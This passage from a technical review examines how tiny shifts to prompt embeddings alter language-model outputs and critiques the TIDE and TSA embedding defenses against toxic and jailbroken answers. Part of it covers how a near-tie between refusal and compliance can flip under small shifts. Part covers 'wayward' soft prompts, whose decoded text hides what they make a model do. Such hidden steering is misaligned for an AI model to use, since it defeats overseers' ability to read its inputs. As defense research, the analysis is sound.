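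One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". The model's top prediction was "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. Along the line between the two prompts, the final state hardly changed near either end but changed abruptly in between. The researchers call the parts with little change stable regions. Between two similar prompts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final state changed at a nearly constant rate.

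They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families. The jumps grew sharper during training and were sharper in larger models. Models with random weights responded almost evenly along the line, so training seems to create the flat regions. The researchers saw similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma.

A shift can leave a stable region without leaving a token's cell, because the region depends on how the model responds, while the cell depends only on where the token embeddings are.

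Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared shifts of equal length in different directions. They shifted rows halfway through the smallest GPT-2 while it processed about two million tokens of text, and measured how much the output distribution changed. Purely random directions had the least effect on average. Shifting a row along the difference between two rows from real text had a larger effect, even when neither of those two rows was related to the text being processed.

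Earlier comparisons were flawed because they moved an embedding row toward another real row. Such a shift also removes part of the original row, and this removal accounts for much of the effect, so giving two shifts the same length isn't enough to make the comparison fair when only one of them removes part of the original.

The same pattern appears in newer models. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested six models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers rotated the last token's row by a chosen angle near the start of the model, without changing its length, and measured the resulting change near the end. To find directions with a clear meaning, they averaged the differences between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

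Small turns again had little effect. In the detailed example from Gemma 2 9B, turning a row toward gender or wealth changed the later row more than turning it equally far in a random direction. An equal mixture of two meaningful directions typically had to turn the row about 5% further than an unmixed one to produce the same response. Across all the directions tested, the change in the output distribution varied by a factor of up to about 70.

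These plateaus are consistent with the damage that Liu and colleagues measured, because an experiment that moves toward another prompt, or in a few random directions, samples only a tiny part of the space and can easily miss the most harmful direction. The plateau experiments also begin after at least one layer has processed the embeddings, so they are indirect evidence about shifts to the prompt matrix.

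### Between "apples" and "bananas"

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced one token's input embedding with points on the straight line from "apples" to "bananas". They asked Llama 3 8B "Are ★ red?", where the star stands for the mixed vector, and the answer moved smoothly from "yes" to "no". By the halfway test, points on the first half of the line still decode to "apples" unless a third token is closer, so some of this shift probably happened before the decoded token changed.

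When the question was whether the mixture was a fruit, the model answered "yes" along the entire line. The shift was the same in both cases, and only the question and the gradient of the output had changed. When the question was about the most common color, the model answered "green" in the middle of the line, which is not simply a blend of its answers at the two ends.

Janiak and colleagues found sudden jumps between unrelated prompts but nearly even changes between similar ones. "Apples" and "bananas" are similar words, so this smooth change seems consistent with their findings.

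### Sensitive in some directions, flat in most

If a model is sensitive within a token's cell, a shift too short to change the decoded token can still change the output considerably, but only in rare directions. For the 15-token prompt, only about 1.3% of random directions have at least 1% of the first-order effect of the direction aligned with the gradient, and practically none have 10%. Someone who tested a few hundred short random shifts could therefore reasonably report that the model was stable, even though a shift of the same length along the gradient could change its answer.

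A useful measure of sensitivity therefore has to specify the direction and length of the shift and the output being measured. For example, shifting the "apples" vector toward "bananas" can affect the output much more when the question is about color than when it is about fruit.

Length can partly make up for a poor direction, because a token's cell has room for very long random shifts. In Llama 3.1 8B, about half of all tokens should still decode correctly after a random shift 14 times as long as their embedding. Over 15 tokens with embeddings of length 1, the total shift would be about 54, which under the first-order formula has the same effect as an aligned shift of only 0.22. But the noise would be so much larger than the original embeddings that the formula no longer applies, and the output would probably change because little of the prompt was left for the model to use.

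## When does a changed probability become a different text?

Almost any shift to the prompt matrix changes the output distribution a little. The text changes only if the program picks a different token somewhere in the answer, which takes either a large shift or two tokens that are nearly tied in probability. Long answers usually contain some near-ties, so even rounding differences can change the text.

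### Overtaking the leading token

Suppose the two most probable next tokens, A and B, have logits of 5.00 and 4.95, and all the others are too low to matter. A shift lowers A's logit by 0.10, to 4.90. The text following A would score 0.8 for toxicity, and the text following B would score 0.2.

| Setting | Probability of A, before | Probability of A, after | Average score, before | Average score, after |
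|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A reader would need thousands of samples at temperature 1 to notice the shift, but it changes the text every time under greedy decoding. If B's logit had been 0.00, the same shift would have left the greedy text unchanged and lowered A's probability at temperature 1 from 99.33% to 99.26%.

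Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition. The greedy choice changes if some other token gains more on the leader than it was behind:

Δz_B − Δz_A > z_A − z_B

In the example, B starts 0.05 behind and gains 0.10. Lowering both logits by 3 would change nothing, so the overall size of a logit change is a poor guide to whether the text will change.

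### One token changes the rest

Once the program has added B instead of A to the input, the two runs contain different tokens. The distance between the embeddings of A and B is usually much larger than the shift that caused the change. By the earlier estimates for Llama, most pairs of tokens are about 1.4 apart, while a TSA step on HarmBench is about 0.3. Later tokens can then differ even where one token was clearly the most probable in the original run.

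A longer answer gives a small shift in the logits more chances to change which token is chosen. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, the top two logits were less than 0.001 apart at about 1% of steps. If each step independently had a 1% chance of being this close, 18% of 20-token continuations (the length in the TIDE experiments) and 72% of 128-token answers (the length in TSA) would contain at least one such step. A shift that moves the logits by more than 0.001 can also change the top token where the gap is wider.

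Until the two runs choose different tokens, the program adds the same embedding rows to the input in both, so a difference in probabilities that doesn't change the chosen token isn't carried into later steps.

### Same prompt, different rounding

Rounding provides a natural experiment because it slightly changes a model's calculations while the prompt matrix and the weights stay the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software splits long sums. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

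In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 in "New York City". Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split many more times later.

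The researchers then replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical, which confirms the cause. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have built on this work.

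Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) also varied the hardware in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With bfloat16 numbers, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave differing answers to over 90% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test. With 32-bit numbers, this fell to 2.2%.

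One of their examples closely resembles the one with A and B. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap between the two logits changed by only about 0.125 from one run to the other.

The effects on whole answers were sometimes large. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, and the length of its answer to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, the corresponding figures were 2 percentage points and about 120 tokens.

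Du and colleagues compared two 16-bit number formats, bfloat16 and FP16, on the same processor. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, produced different texts in the two formats for 59 of 100 grade-school math problems. Where those texts diverged, the top two logits were 0.039 apart on average, versus 5.73 at comparable steps in the 41 pairs that agreed. The rounding differences were no larger in the pairs that diverged.

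This comparison is partly circular, since a small disturbance can only reorder tokens with close scores. In a second, more convincing test, the researchers recalculated the final logits with 32-bit numbers only at steps where the gap was below 0.001, and the number of identical pairs rose from 41 to 63.

Different text doesn't necessarily mean different content. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote programs in bfloat16 and FP16, the text was identical for only 26.2% of the tasks, but the two programs both passed or both failed on 97.6%. The math results were less stable. Of 100 problems, the model solved 9 only in bfloat16 and 10 only in FP16, although its total scores were close, at 27 and 28.

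Feeding a model's output back into it can amplify small differences or shrink them. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) examines loops with continuous feedback, where no token choice can erase a small difference. Pairs of runs that differed only in how the software arranged the batch ended with different top tokens in 173 of 192 chaotic cases. This happened in only 7 of 192 cases where the loop settled into a repeating cycle, because the cycle pulled the two runs back together.

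These experiments set a baseline for sub-lexical perturbations. The TSA step on Llama changed a typical number in an embedding by about 40 times the spacing between adjacent bfloat16 numbers, so long answers would very likely change at least a little. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the perturbation did anything useful, unless researchers also rerun the original prompt under the same conditions. A consistent move toward harmless answers is better evidence, since there is no reason to expect rounding to favor them.

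### A score that changes in jumps

Greedy decoding divides the space of prompt matrices into regions, each of which produces a single text. Suppose that for some matrix X, one token has a strictly higher logit than every other token at each step. The logits change continuously with X, so any small enough shift leaves the same token highest at each step, and the text and its score Φ(X) stay the same.

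The score is therefore constant within each region and can jump at the boundaries, where two tokens tie. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so even someone with full access to the model and the scorer could not use that gradient to find a better prompt matrix. They could still use the gradients of the logits, as the PGD attack does.

Rounding makes the boundaries between embeddings that produce different tokens irregular. Islam and colleagues adjusted a prompt's embeddings until two tokens were almost equally likely, then tested a grid of tiny shifts around that point. The most likely token differed between neighboring grid points, only 10⁻¹⁰ apart, about 16% of the time. On a plot, the points for the two tokens are scattered among each other.

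These jumps conflict with the theory behind TIDE and TSA. The derivation requires Φ to be Lipschitz, meaning that the score can change by at most some fixed number L per unit of distance. Suppose two matrices on either side of a boundary have scores of 0.8 and 0.2. L must be at least 600 if they are 0.001 apart, and at least 600,000 if they are 0.000001 apart. Such matrices can be arbitrarily close together, so no fixed L is large enough. Under greedy decoding, Φ can be Lipschitz only if every prompt matrix gets the same score, which would leave nothing to optimize.

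Saglam and Kalogerias discuss a smaller problem in the TSA paper. The score is the highest of 13 harm ratings, so its slope can change suddenly when a different category becomes the highest. They say the same category stayed highest throughout each optimization, which leaves "a single smooth category score". But the rating for a single category also jumps when the text changes.

### Two ways to restore a slope

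The algorithm already includes one remedy, because its gradient estimate describes the average score over random shifts, not Φ itself. Averaging with normally distributed noise makes any bounded function smooth, even one with jumps. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the slope of the average is at most about 0.4/μ.

The simplest case has a single input x. The score is 0.8 when x is below zero and 0.2 when x is above zero, so it is flat around x = −0.1. If μ is 0.1, a probe from that point crosses zero when its random number is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. Crossing lowers the score by 0.6, and the estimate averages −1.45 over many probes. Subtracting a multiple of this estimate increases x, moving it toward the better text.

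At x = −0.5, only about one probe in 3.5 million crosses zero. If all eight probes return the same text, the estimate is exactly zero. The published algorithm then divides zero by zero, and it has no rule for this case. A real prompt matrix has boundaries in many directions, so a probe is more likely to cross at least one.

The formula therefore works without the Lipschitz assumption, but some of its guarantees no longer hold. The gradient of Φ is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient of the average can't approximate it. The average can also differ noticeably from the score of the actual prompt. At x = −0.1, the average is 0.70 and the prompt's score is 0.80.

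The slope of the average can change completely over a distance of about μ, and the steps in the nine experiments were 10 to 150 times as long as μ. So the theory doesn't guarantee that a full step lowers the score.

The other remedy is to average over sampled texts. At any temperature above zero, each possible text y has a probability p(y | X), the product of its tokens' probabilities. The average score is

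Σ_y p(y | X) h(y)

where h is the scorer. The probabilities change smoothly with X, so this sum does too, even though each h(y) is a fixed number. In the example with A and B, it falls from 0.51 to 0.49 at temperature 1, where the greedy score drops from 0.80 to 0.20.

In their temperature 1.0 experiments, Saglam and Kalogerias averaged the toxicity scores of eight texts. They note that the expected toxicity is smooth in X even when the individual scores are noisy. GPT-2 Large needed 2.22 rounds on average, compared with 3.17 at temperature 0.1, and Qwen3 needed 1.35, compared with 1.63. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the reduction to the averaging, but the temperature also differed between the two sets of experiments.

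Eight texts give only a rough estimate of the average. If each text is equally likely to score 0.8 or 0.2, the mean of eight is typically off by about 0.11, which is much larger than the change of about 0.015 in the example.

Most of the TIDE and TSA results use temperature 0.1. The average score is still smooth at this temperature, but at a tie it is ten times as steep as at temperature 1, and away from ties it is almost flat. Saglam and Kalogerias justify using one text per probe by treating the output at this temperature as nearly deterministic. But the more deterministic the output is, the more the score behaves like a series of jumps, so this justification undermines the reason for expecting a smooth score.

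### Refuse or comply

The near-tie that matters most in a chat model may come at the start of the answer. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a word of agreement 55% of the time and with a refusal 45% of the time. At temperature 0.1, it agrees 88% of the time. Shifting the gap between the two logits by 0.4 toward refusal reverses these odds, so the model refuses 88% of the time at temperature 0.1.

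The rest of an answer usually follows from its opening. A model that has written "I can't help" is likely to continue with a refusal, and one that has written "Here are the steps" is likely to list them. A small change in the logits at one step can therefore change the whole answer, even though the prompt's embeddings have hardly changed.

The two most likely first tokens of an answer are often close in probability. Islam and colleagues measured the gap between their logits for 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found an average of 0.62. A gap of that size makes the leading token about 1.9 times as probable as the next. They didn't report which tokens these were, and both may often have begun a refusal. If "I'm sorry" replaced "Sorry", for example, the text would change but the model would still refuse.

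Results from TSA on the same model also suggest a sudden switch. When Saglam and Kalogerias lowered the stopping threshold from 0.1 to 0.01, the optimization still took fewer than two rounds on average, and the mean harm score fell to 0.001. They conclude that the score changes steeply near the boundary between safe and harmful answers. If the answers had become milder gradually, the stricter threshold should have required more rounds.

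The same reasoning may help explain why RESTA left most of the harmful answers in place. If agreement is slightly more likely than refusal in most of its noisy copies of the prompt, the vote on the opening tokens selects agreement, and the model continues from there. TSA's scorer instead gives higher scores to shifts that lead to harmless text, even if only a minority of the copies do.

Comparing the answers before and after optimization would test this explanation. If they usually diverge within the first few tokens, where the original model's top candidates had nearly equal probabilities, then a small change in the logits was enough. If they diverge much later, or where one token was clearly the most probable, the shift must have changed the model's predictions more.

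## Did the optimization find a direction, or did the scorer select lucky outputs?

The published results don't settle this, and the answer may differ between experiments. TIDE made mild text slightly milder even where the scorer had almost nothing to reject, so its estimated gradients probably carried some information. TSA's steps on Llama 3.1 were so poorly aligned with any gradient that much of its success may have come from repeated chances to pass the scorer's test.

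### Two explanations

One explanation is that the estimated gradient points at least roughly toward safer text, and each step moves the prompt matrix that way. The other is that nearly any shift of the same size changes the model's answer. Some of the new answers are harmless by chance, and the loop ends when the scorer detects one.

If each new answer has a 50% chance of being harmless, selection leaves only about one prompt in 1,000 with a harmful answer after ten rounds. Those odds are plausible for Llama, which had already answered 1,782 of the 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts acceptably and was probably close to refusing some of the other 218.

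Saglam and Kalogerias left out error bars for TSA because they considered its effects far larger than random sampling could plausibly produce. But a loop that stops at a good answer can turn ordinary sampling variation into a large effect. Their reason would be a good one if the program instead reported one random answer per prompt.

### How closely eight probes approximate the gradient

The published settings are enough to calculate how closely an estimated step should align with the true gradient. Neither paper includes this calculation, which assumes that the average score changes linearly over the length of a probe.

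Let G be the length of the true gradient, D the number of entries in the prompt matrix, and aᵢ the component of probe Uᵢ along the gradient. The score then changes by μGaᵢ for each probe, and the estimate is

g = (G/N) Σᵢ aᵢUᵢ

Each aᵢ is a normal draw with variance 1, so the aᵢ² average about 1 and the part of g along the gradient has length of about G. The rest of g is noise. Each probe has length √D, and the probes are nearly at right angles to each other, so the noise has length of about G√(D/N). The cosine between the estimate and the gradient is therefore about

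1 / √(1 + D/N) = √(N / (N + D))

For a 142-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, the embedding matrix has D = 581,632 entries. With eight probes, the cosine between the step and the gradient is about 0.004, so the two are roughly 0.2 degrees from perpendicular. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take about 194,000 probes. With eight, a TSA step of length 1.3 moves the matrix about 0.005 along the gradient, a twentieth of the 0.1 budget in the PGD attack.

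The same assumption limits how much one step can lower the score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no probe can change the score by more than 1. This limits G to about 1/μ, so a step of length η can lower the score by at most about (η/μ)√(N/D). The table applies both formulas to TSA's settings for a WildJailbreak prompt of average length, excluding the chat template's tokens.

| Model | Cosine with the gradient | Largest fall in score per step | Average rounds |
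|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.004 | 0.66 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.003 | 0.17 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.004 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Phi-3.5 4B | 0.004 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.007 | 0.16 | 5.7 |

Llama has the lowest limit but needed the fewest rounds. Its mean harm score over all 2,000 prompts fell from 0.106 to 0.012. If only the 218 optimized prompts changed, their scores fell by about 0.86 on average, usually in a single step. If the score were linear, one step could lower it by at most 0.05. For GPT-OSS, whose probes were much shorter, the limit is high enough for one or two steps to succeed.

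So the linear version of the direction explanation fails for Llama. The limit would not apply to a score that drops steeply very close to the original prompt and then stays low. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest something like this, with Llama's harmful answers lying near a "broad safe basin" that even a crude direction can reach. They cite earlier work in which disguised harmful prompts and benign ones had very similar internal representations. But if the basin is broad enough for a step almost at right angles to the gradient to reach it, many random steps probably reach it too.

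### When every probe gives a harmless answer

The estimate can also lose all information about direction. Suppose the original answer scores 0.8 and all eight probes lead to refusals that score 0. Every bracket in the formula is then −0.8/μ, so

g = −(0.8/μ) · (1/N) Σᵢ Uᵢ

The step therefore moves the matrix a distance η in a random direction, given by the sum of eight random matrices. This would be the kind of undirected shift that the selection explanation describes.

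Small differences between the probes' scores barely help. If the scores range from 0.01 to 0.05, the probes' weights differ by only about 5%, and the random sum still dominates. Subtracting the probes' average score instead of the original answer's score would remove most of this random part. This choice can matter a lot with eight probes, although it would make no difference with infinitely many.

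How often this happened is unclear. On Llama, TSA's probes were probably several times as long as the embeddings they altered, and a model that can't interpret a request is unlikely to answer it harmfully. But most of the harmful answers remained when RESTA added noise of nearly the same size, so the model presumably still began to comply on many of the noisy copies. RESTA's noise affects only the user's tokens and the opening of the answer, though, so TSA's probes may have disrupted the answers more.

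### What the sensitivity tests measured

If the direction matters, more probes should help. By the cosine formula, going from 1 probe to 32 makes the useful part of each step 5.7 times as long, and going from 1 to 128, as in the TIDE tests, makes it 11 times as long. But extra probes made little difference in either paper.

Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that the direction "need not be especially precise". They made the same argument for TIDE, noting that others had got good results with a single probe. But a single probe determines only whether the algorithm moves forward or backward along a random line.

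One probe per step can be enough when there are many steps, because the errors average out. Fine-tuning with zeroth-order estimates usually relies on this averaging. For instance, *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Random Subspaces* (2025) plots cosine similarities of roughly 0.055 to 0.07 over 20,000 training steps. TSA ran for an average of between one and about six steps, so even its longest typical runs combined only about 50 probes.

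If changing the number of probes doesn't change the results, that doesn't prove the scorer selected lucky outputs either. *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) concludes that the value of extra queries depends entirely on how an algorithm combines them, and TIDE and TSA take a simple average.

Varying the probe scale μ from 0.005 to 0.15 also made little difference on Llama. This alone is ambiguous, because μ does not appear in the cosine formula. However, μ does affect how far a linear score could fall in one step, which was at most 0.96 at the smallest μ and 0.03 at the largest. Similar results at both ends therefore suggest that they came mostly from something other than a steady slope.

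During tuning, most settings with large steps performed about equally well and differed only modestly in the number of rounds, as one would expect if any large enough shift produces a new answer.

These tests are less informative than they look because the loop runs until the score is low or ten rounds have passed, so a badly aimed search can reach the same final score as a well-aimed one. The number of rounds would show the difference, but Saglam and Kalogerias plotted it only for the tests of the stopping threshold.

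### A constant chance per round

The average number of rounds also lets us test whether each round has the same chance q of producing a harmless answer, regardless of earlier rounds. On WildJailbreak, Gemma 3 averaged 5.7 rounds with a maximum of ten, which would imply a q of about 0.13. About 24% of its flagged prompts should then still have no harmless answer after ten rounds. The actual figure was 21% (59 of 278).

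On HarmBench, Gemma 3 averaged 6.3 rounds, which implies a q of about 0.11 and a failure rate of 32%. The actual rate was 33% (14 of 42). For Qwen3 on WildJailbreak, an average of 2.1 rounds implies that fewer than one of the 165 flagged prompts should fail, and none did.

Gradient descent should do better than this in later rounds, since each round builds on the last. The close match suggests that Gemma 3's rounds were more like separate attempts. The match is far from conclusive, because some prompts that entered the loop had not been flagged, and mixing easy and hard prompts could hide real progress. TIDE's results also don't fit a single constant chance per round, because GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.1 needed almost the same number of rounds on the toxic prompts (3.17 and 3.15) but ended with toxic rates of 0.003 and 0.060.

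### The scorer that stops the loop also grades it

To find out whether TSA's optimization found a direction or the scorer selected a lucky output, we would have to generate new answers from the final prompt matrix and score those. The answer that ended the search can't settle this, just as someone who rolls a die until it shows a six can't use that six to tell whether the die is loaded.

Saglam and Kalogerias don't state whether they did this. They report three answers per prompt, but these could be three new answers from one final matrix or the last answers from three separate runs of the loop. The highest scores after optimization suggest the second. For the four models with no remaining flagged answers, the highest score on each of the three sets of prompts was between 0.096 and 0.100, at or just below the stopping threshold of 0.1. If the answers had been newly generated from a final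 matrix, at least a few of the thousands would probably have scored above the threshold.

If the reported scores are the ones that stopped the loop, the count of zero flagged answers mostly shows that the loop always found an acceptable answer within ten rounds. It doesn't show how often the same shifted prompt would give a harmful answer if it were run repeatedly.

TIDE's results at temperature 1.0 have a similar cutoff. None of GPT-2 Large's roughly 30,000 continuations scored above the stopping threshold of 0.5. With RAD at β = 100, average maximum toxicity was only slightly higher, but 22.6% of the prompts had at least one text above 0.5. Selection among the texts would naturally produce such a sharp cutoff at the threshold, whereas a shift alone probably would not.

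Detoxify, the second classifier, also gave TIDE's continuations low scores, but it rated the same texts that the loop had produced. Mild texts should also score low on a second classifier, whether the optimization found a direction or the first scorer selected lucky outputs.

### Evidence for a direction

The best evidence that the optimization found a direction comes from TIDE's least dramatic results, those on BOLD's 23,679 mostly mild prompts. TIDE nearly always took one step there and returned the result, so there were very few outputs to select from.

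Toxicity still fell in all four models. For Qwen3, the share of original prompts with a toxic continuation was 0.000 to three decimal places, and the average number of rounds was 1.00, but mean toxicity fell from 0.024 to 0.021 and average maximum toxicity from 0.031 to 0.025. These changes are small, but with so many prompts they are unlikely to be due to chance. If the shifts had produced new continuations at random, the increases and decreases should have roughly canceled out.

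A rough gradient could produce an effect of this size. For a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 Large, the linear calculation gives a fall in toxicity of about 0.37 times the typical change caused by a probe. Mean toxicity on BOLD fell from 0.042 to 0.030 in that model, so a typical probe would only have to change the score by about 0.03 to explain the drop. The remaining alternative is that a shift in any direction makes a model's text a little blander. Perplexity hardly changed, but it measures fluency, so it can't rule this out.

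RESTA's poor results are only weak evidence for a direction. Its noise is undirected, but it also differs from TSA in its use of the scorer and the size of its shifts. RESTA takes a majority vote, while TSA needs only one success. If 30% of shifted prompts led to harmless answers, a majority of ten copies would be harmless only about 5% of the time, but at least one would be harmless 97% of the time. RESTA's noise also moves each token's vector by about 5.1, compared with 0.11 for a TSA step on WildJailbreak.

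Saglam and Kalogerias also report that they reversed the sign of the step to look for more harmful answers and found none that were meaningfully harmful. This fits selection slightly better than it fits a learned direction, because a scorer can't select harmful answers if nearby shifts rarely produce them.

### The missing control

Saglam and Kalogerias compared their methods with other defenses, but not with the same loop without its gradient estimate. An experiment could test whether the estimated direction matters by replacing each estimated step with a random step of the same length, while keeping the scorer and the stopping rule. If the direction matters, the random version should need more rounds or leave more harmful answers.

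The comparison should also allow both versions the same number of generated texts. A one-round TSA run uses ten: one from the original prompt, eight from the probes and one from the shifted prompt. With ten texts, a random search could test the original prompt and nine different shifts. If each shift had a 30% chance of giving a harmless answer, the search would succeed 96% of the time, so TSA's single informed step would have to succeed more often than that to justify the probes.

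A second control would leave the embeddings alone and generate more answers. Resampling might work better than the low temperature suggests. In the earlier example, a model that is 55% likely to agree at temperature 1 still refuses about 12% of the time at temperature 0.1, so nine attempts would include at least one refusal about 68% of the time. If resampling did as well as TSA, the shift would be unnecessary. If random shifts did well and resampling did not, shifting the embeddings would help, but the direction of the shift would not matter.

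Another easy test would be to reverse each step while still stopping at low scores. If the scorer is just selecting lucky outputs, a step away from the supposedly safer text should work about as well as a step toward it. In every version of the test, the final comparison should use new answers from the final matrix, scored by a classifier that was not used in the search.

Some of the evidence may already exist, because TIDE and TSA score every probe's text but use the scores only to compute the step. Publishing those scores would show how often an undirected shift led to harmless text, although the probes were usually much longer than the steps.

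The decoding result holds whether the optimization found a direction or the scorer selected lucky outputs. The token a shifted vector decodes to depends on where the vector ends up, and vectors shifted randomly by as little as TSA's steps on Llama would almost certainly decode to the same tokens. Even if selection explains the harmless answers, the model generated them from vectors that decode to the original prompt.

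## How far can behaviour change while the decoded prompt stays the same?

Using gradients and training examples, researchers can find prompt vectors that make a model perform a task unrelated to the text the vectors decode to. The model can perform the task almost as well as it could with no limits on the vectors. The decoded text is therefore poor evidence of how altered vectors affect the model's behaviour.

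### Sorting news with an unrelated instruction

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) asked whether the tokens nearest to a soft prompt explain what it does. One of their soft prompts made GPT-2 sort news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, but its vectors decoded to an instruction to state the conclusion that follows from two given facts.

They call this mismatch waywardness and state it as a hypothesis. Let ℓ(P) be the model's average error on a task when the soft prompt P comes before each input, and let P* be the best soft prompt with T vectors. For every length T, model and task, they propose, there is a small number Δ such that for any text of T tokens, some soft prompt P satisfies

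|ℓ(P) − ℓ(P*)| < Δ, and P decodes to that text.

The text can be irrelevant to the task or even contradict it. The hypothesis doesn't specify how small Δ must be, so the experiments can only estimate it. The hypothesis compares P with the best soft prompt, so it doesn't imply that vectors near a given text can make a model do something that no soft prompt could.

To find such prompts, the researchers chose a target text, started from its ordinary embeddings E, and trained the vectors to minimize

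ℓ(P) + γ‖P − E‖²/T

The second term pulls the vectors back toward the text. Setting its weight, γ, to 0 gives ordinary soft prompt training. The experiments mostly used γ = 0.01, which makes the pull weak. Moving every vector in a 14-token prompt by a distance of 1 adds only 0.01 to the total, as does moving a single vector by 3.7. A few vectors can therefore leave their cells if this helps with the task.

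They trained prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks. The 62 target texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text. The table gives averages over all the texts and three training runs. Word overlap is an F1 score, which penalizes both missing and extra words. Relative loss is the drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy.

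| Task | Accuracy with γ = 0 | Accuracy with γ = 0.01 | Relative loss | Word overlap with the target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

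For every task except TREC, the overlap was at least 94% and the relative loss was no more than about 2%. The researchers suggest that TREC may be an exception because effective prompts for it are hard to learn.

The decoded text often didn't match the target exactly. An overlap of 94% usually means one wrong word, and the score ignores punctuation, articles and word endings, so even 100% doesn't guarantee identical tokens. Some of the wrong words hinted at the task. In one prompt for rating films, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the five ratings. This result is weaker than the one reported for TIDE and TSA, in which every token stayed the same.

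Another prompt for the same task and target text worked almost as well without the wrong words. It had 100% overlap and an accuracy of 51.2%, compared with 53.6% for the prompt with "terrible sheep". On the news task and the easier film task, a stronger pull brought the overlap close to 100%, with a relative loss in accuracy of less than 1%.

The decoding rule may account for some of the mismatches, because the training penalty used Euclidean distance but the researchers decoded by dot product.

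They also tried target texts that correctly described the task. The average relative loss was 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for unrelated texts, so a decoded prompt that described the task was no more effective.

Prompt length mattered more. With four tokens, the overlap fell below 60%, but with 14 or more it was close to 100% and accuracy barely fell. Larger models also lost less accuracy. On the easier film task, the relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest, which has 1.5 billion weights.

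Each of these soft prompts applied to every input in its task. In a footnote, Khashabi and colleagues suggest that the same idea could be used to control generated text with a separate prompt for each case, and TIDE later did something similar.

### Why one text allows so many behaviors

One of the two reasons Khashabi and colleagues give for waywardness is that infinitely many vectors decode to each token. They prove this by showing that there are infinitely many within the token's safe radius alone.

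This proof works for ordinary distances, but not for the dot product, which isn't a distance. Suppose three tokens have the embeddings (2, 0), (4, 2) and (6, −1), and a fourth has (4, 0.5). The fourth embedding is a weighted average of the other three, so its dot product with any vector is the same weighted average of their dot products. It can never be the highest, so no vector decodes to the fourth token. Khashabi and colleagues list rules that aren't true distances among the degenerate exceptions to their claim, although they used one in their own experiments. This probably makes little practical difference, because most of their target tokens decoded correctly.

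If small shifts didn't affect a model's output, a cell would still contain infinitely many vectors, but they would all produce the same behavior. The number of vectors in a cell therefore doesn't explain why they produce different behavior.

The other reason is that deep networks can compute very complicated functions of their inputs. A soft prompt enters before the first layer, so every layer can amplify or redirect its effect. Even a small region of input vectors could therefore contain prompts for many tasks.

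The evidence for this second reason is only suggestive. The smaller losses in larger models fit it, but the largest GPT-2 also has longer embeddings than the smallest (1,600 numbers compared with 768), as well as more layers (48 compared with 12), and is a better language model. The theorems about expressive power that Khashabi and colleagues cite concern what a network can compute with suitably chosen weights, but they do not show how a trained network with fixed weights responds to changes within one token's cell. A more direct test would limit how far the vectors can move and then check how many behaviours are still possible.

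### Turning a strawberry into a sombrero

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, ran a test of this kind on three models that connect text with images: Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images, OWL-v2, which finds objects in them, and a version of CLIP, which classifies them. They trained new word embeddings for 40 visual concepts, such as a particular toy duck, using eight pictures of each.

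Each new embedding started from that of an existing word, the anchor, and had to stay near it. The limit was

‖v − a‖ / ‖b − a‖ ≤ δ

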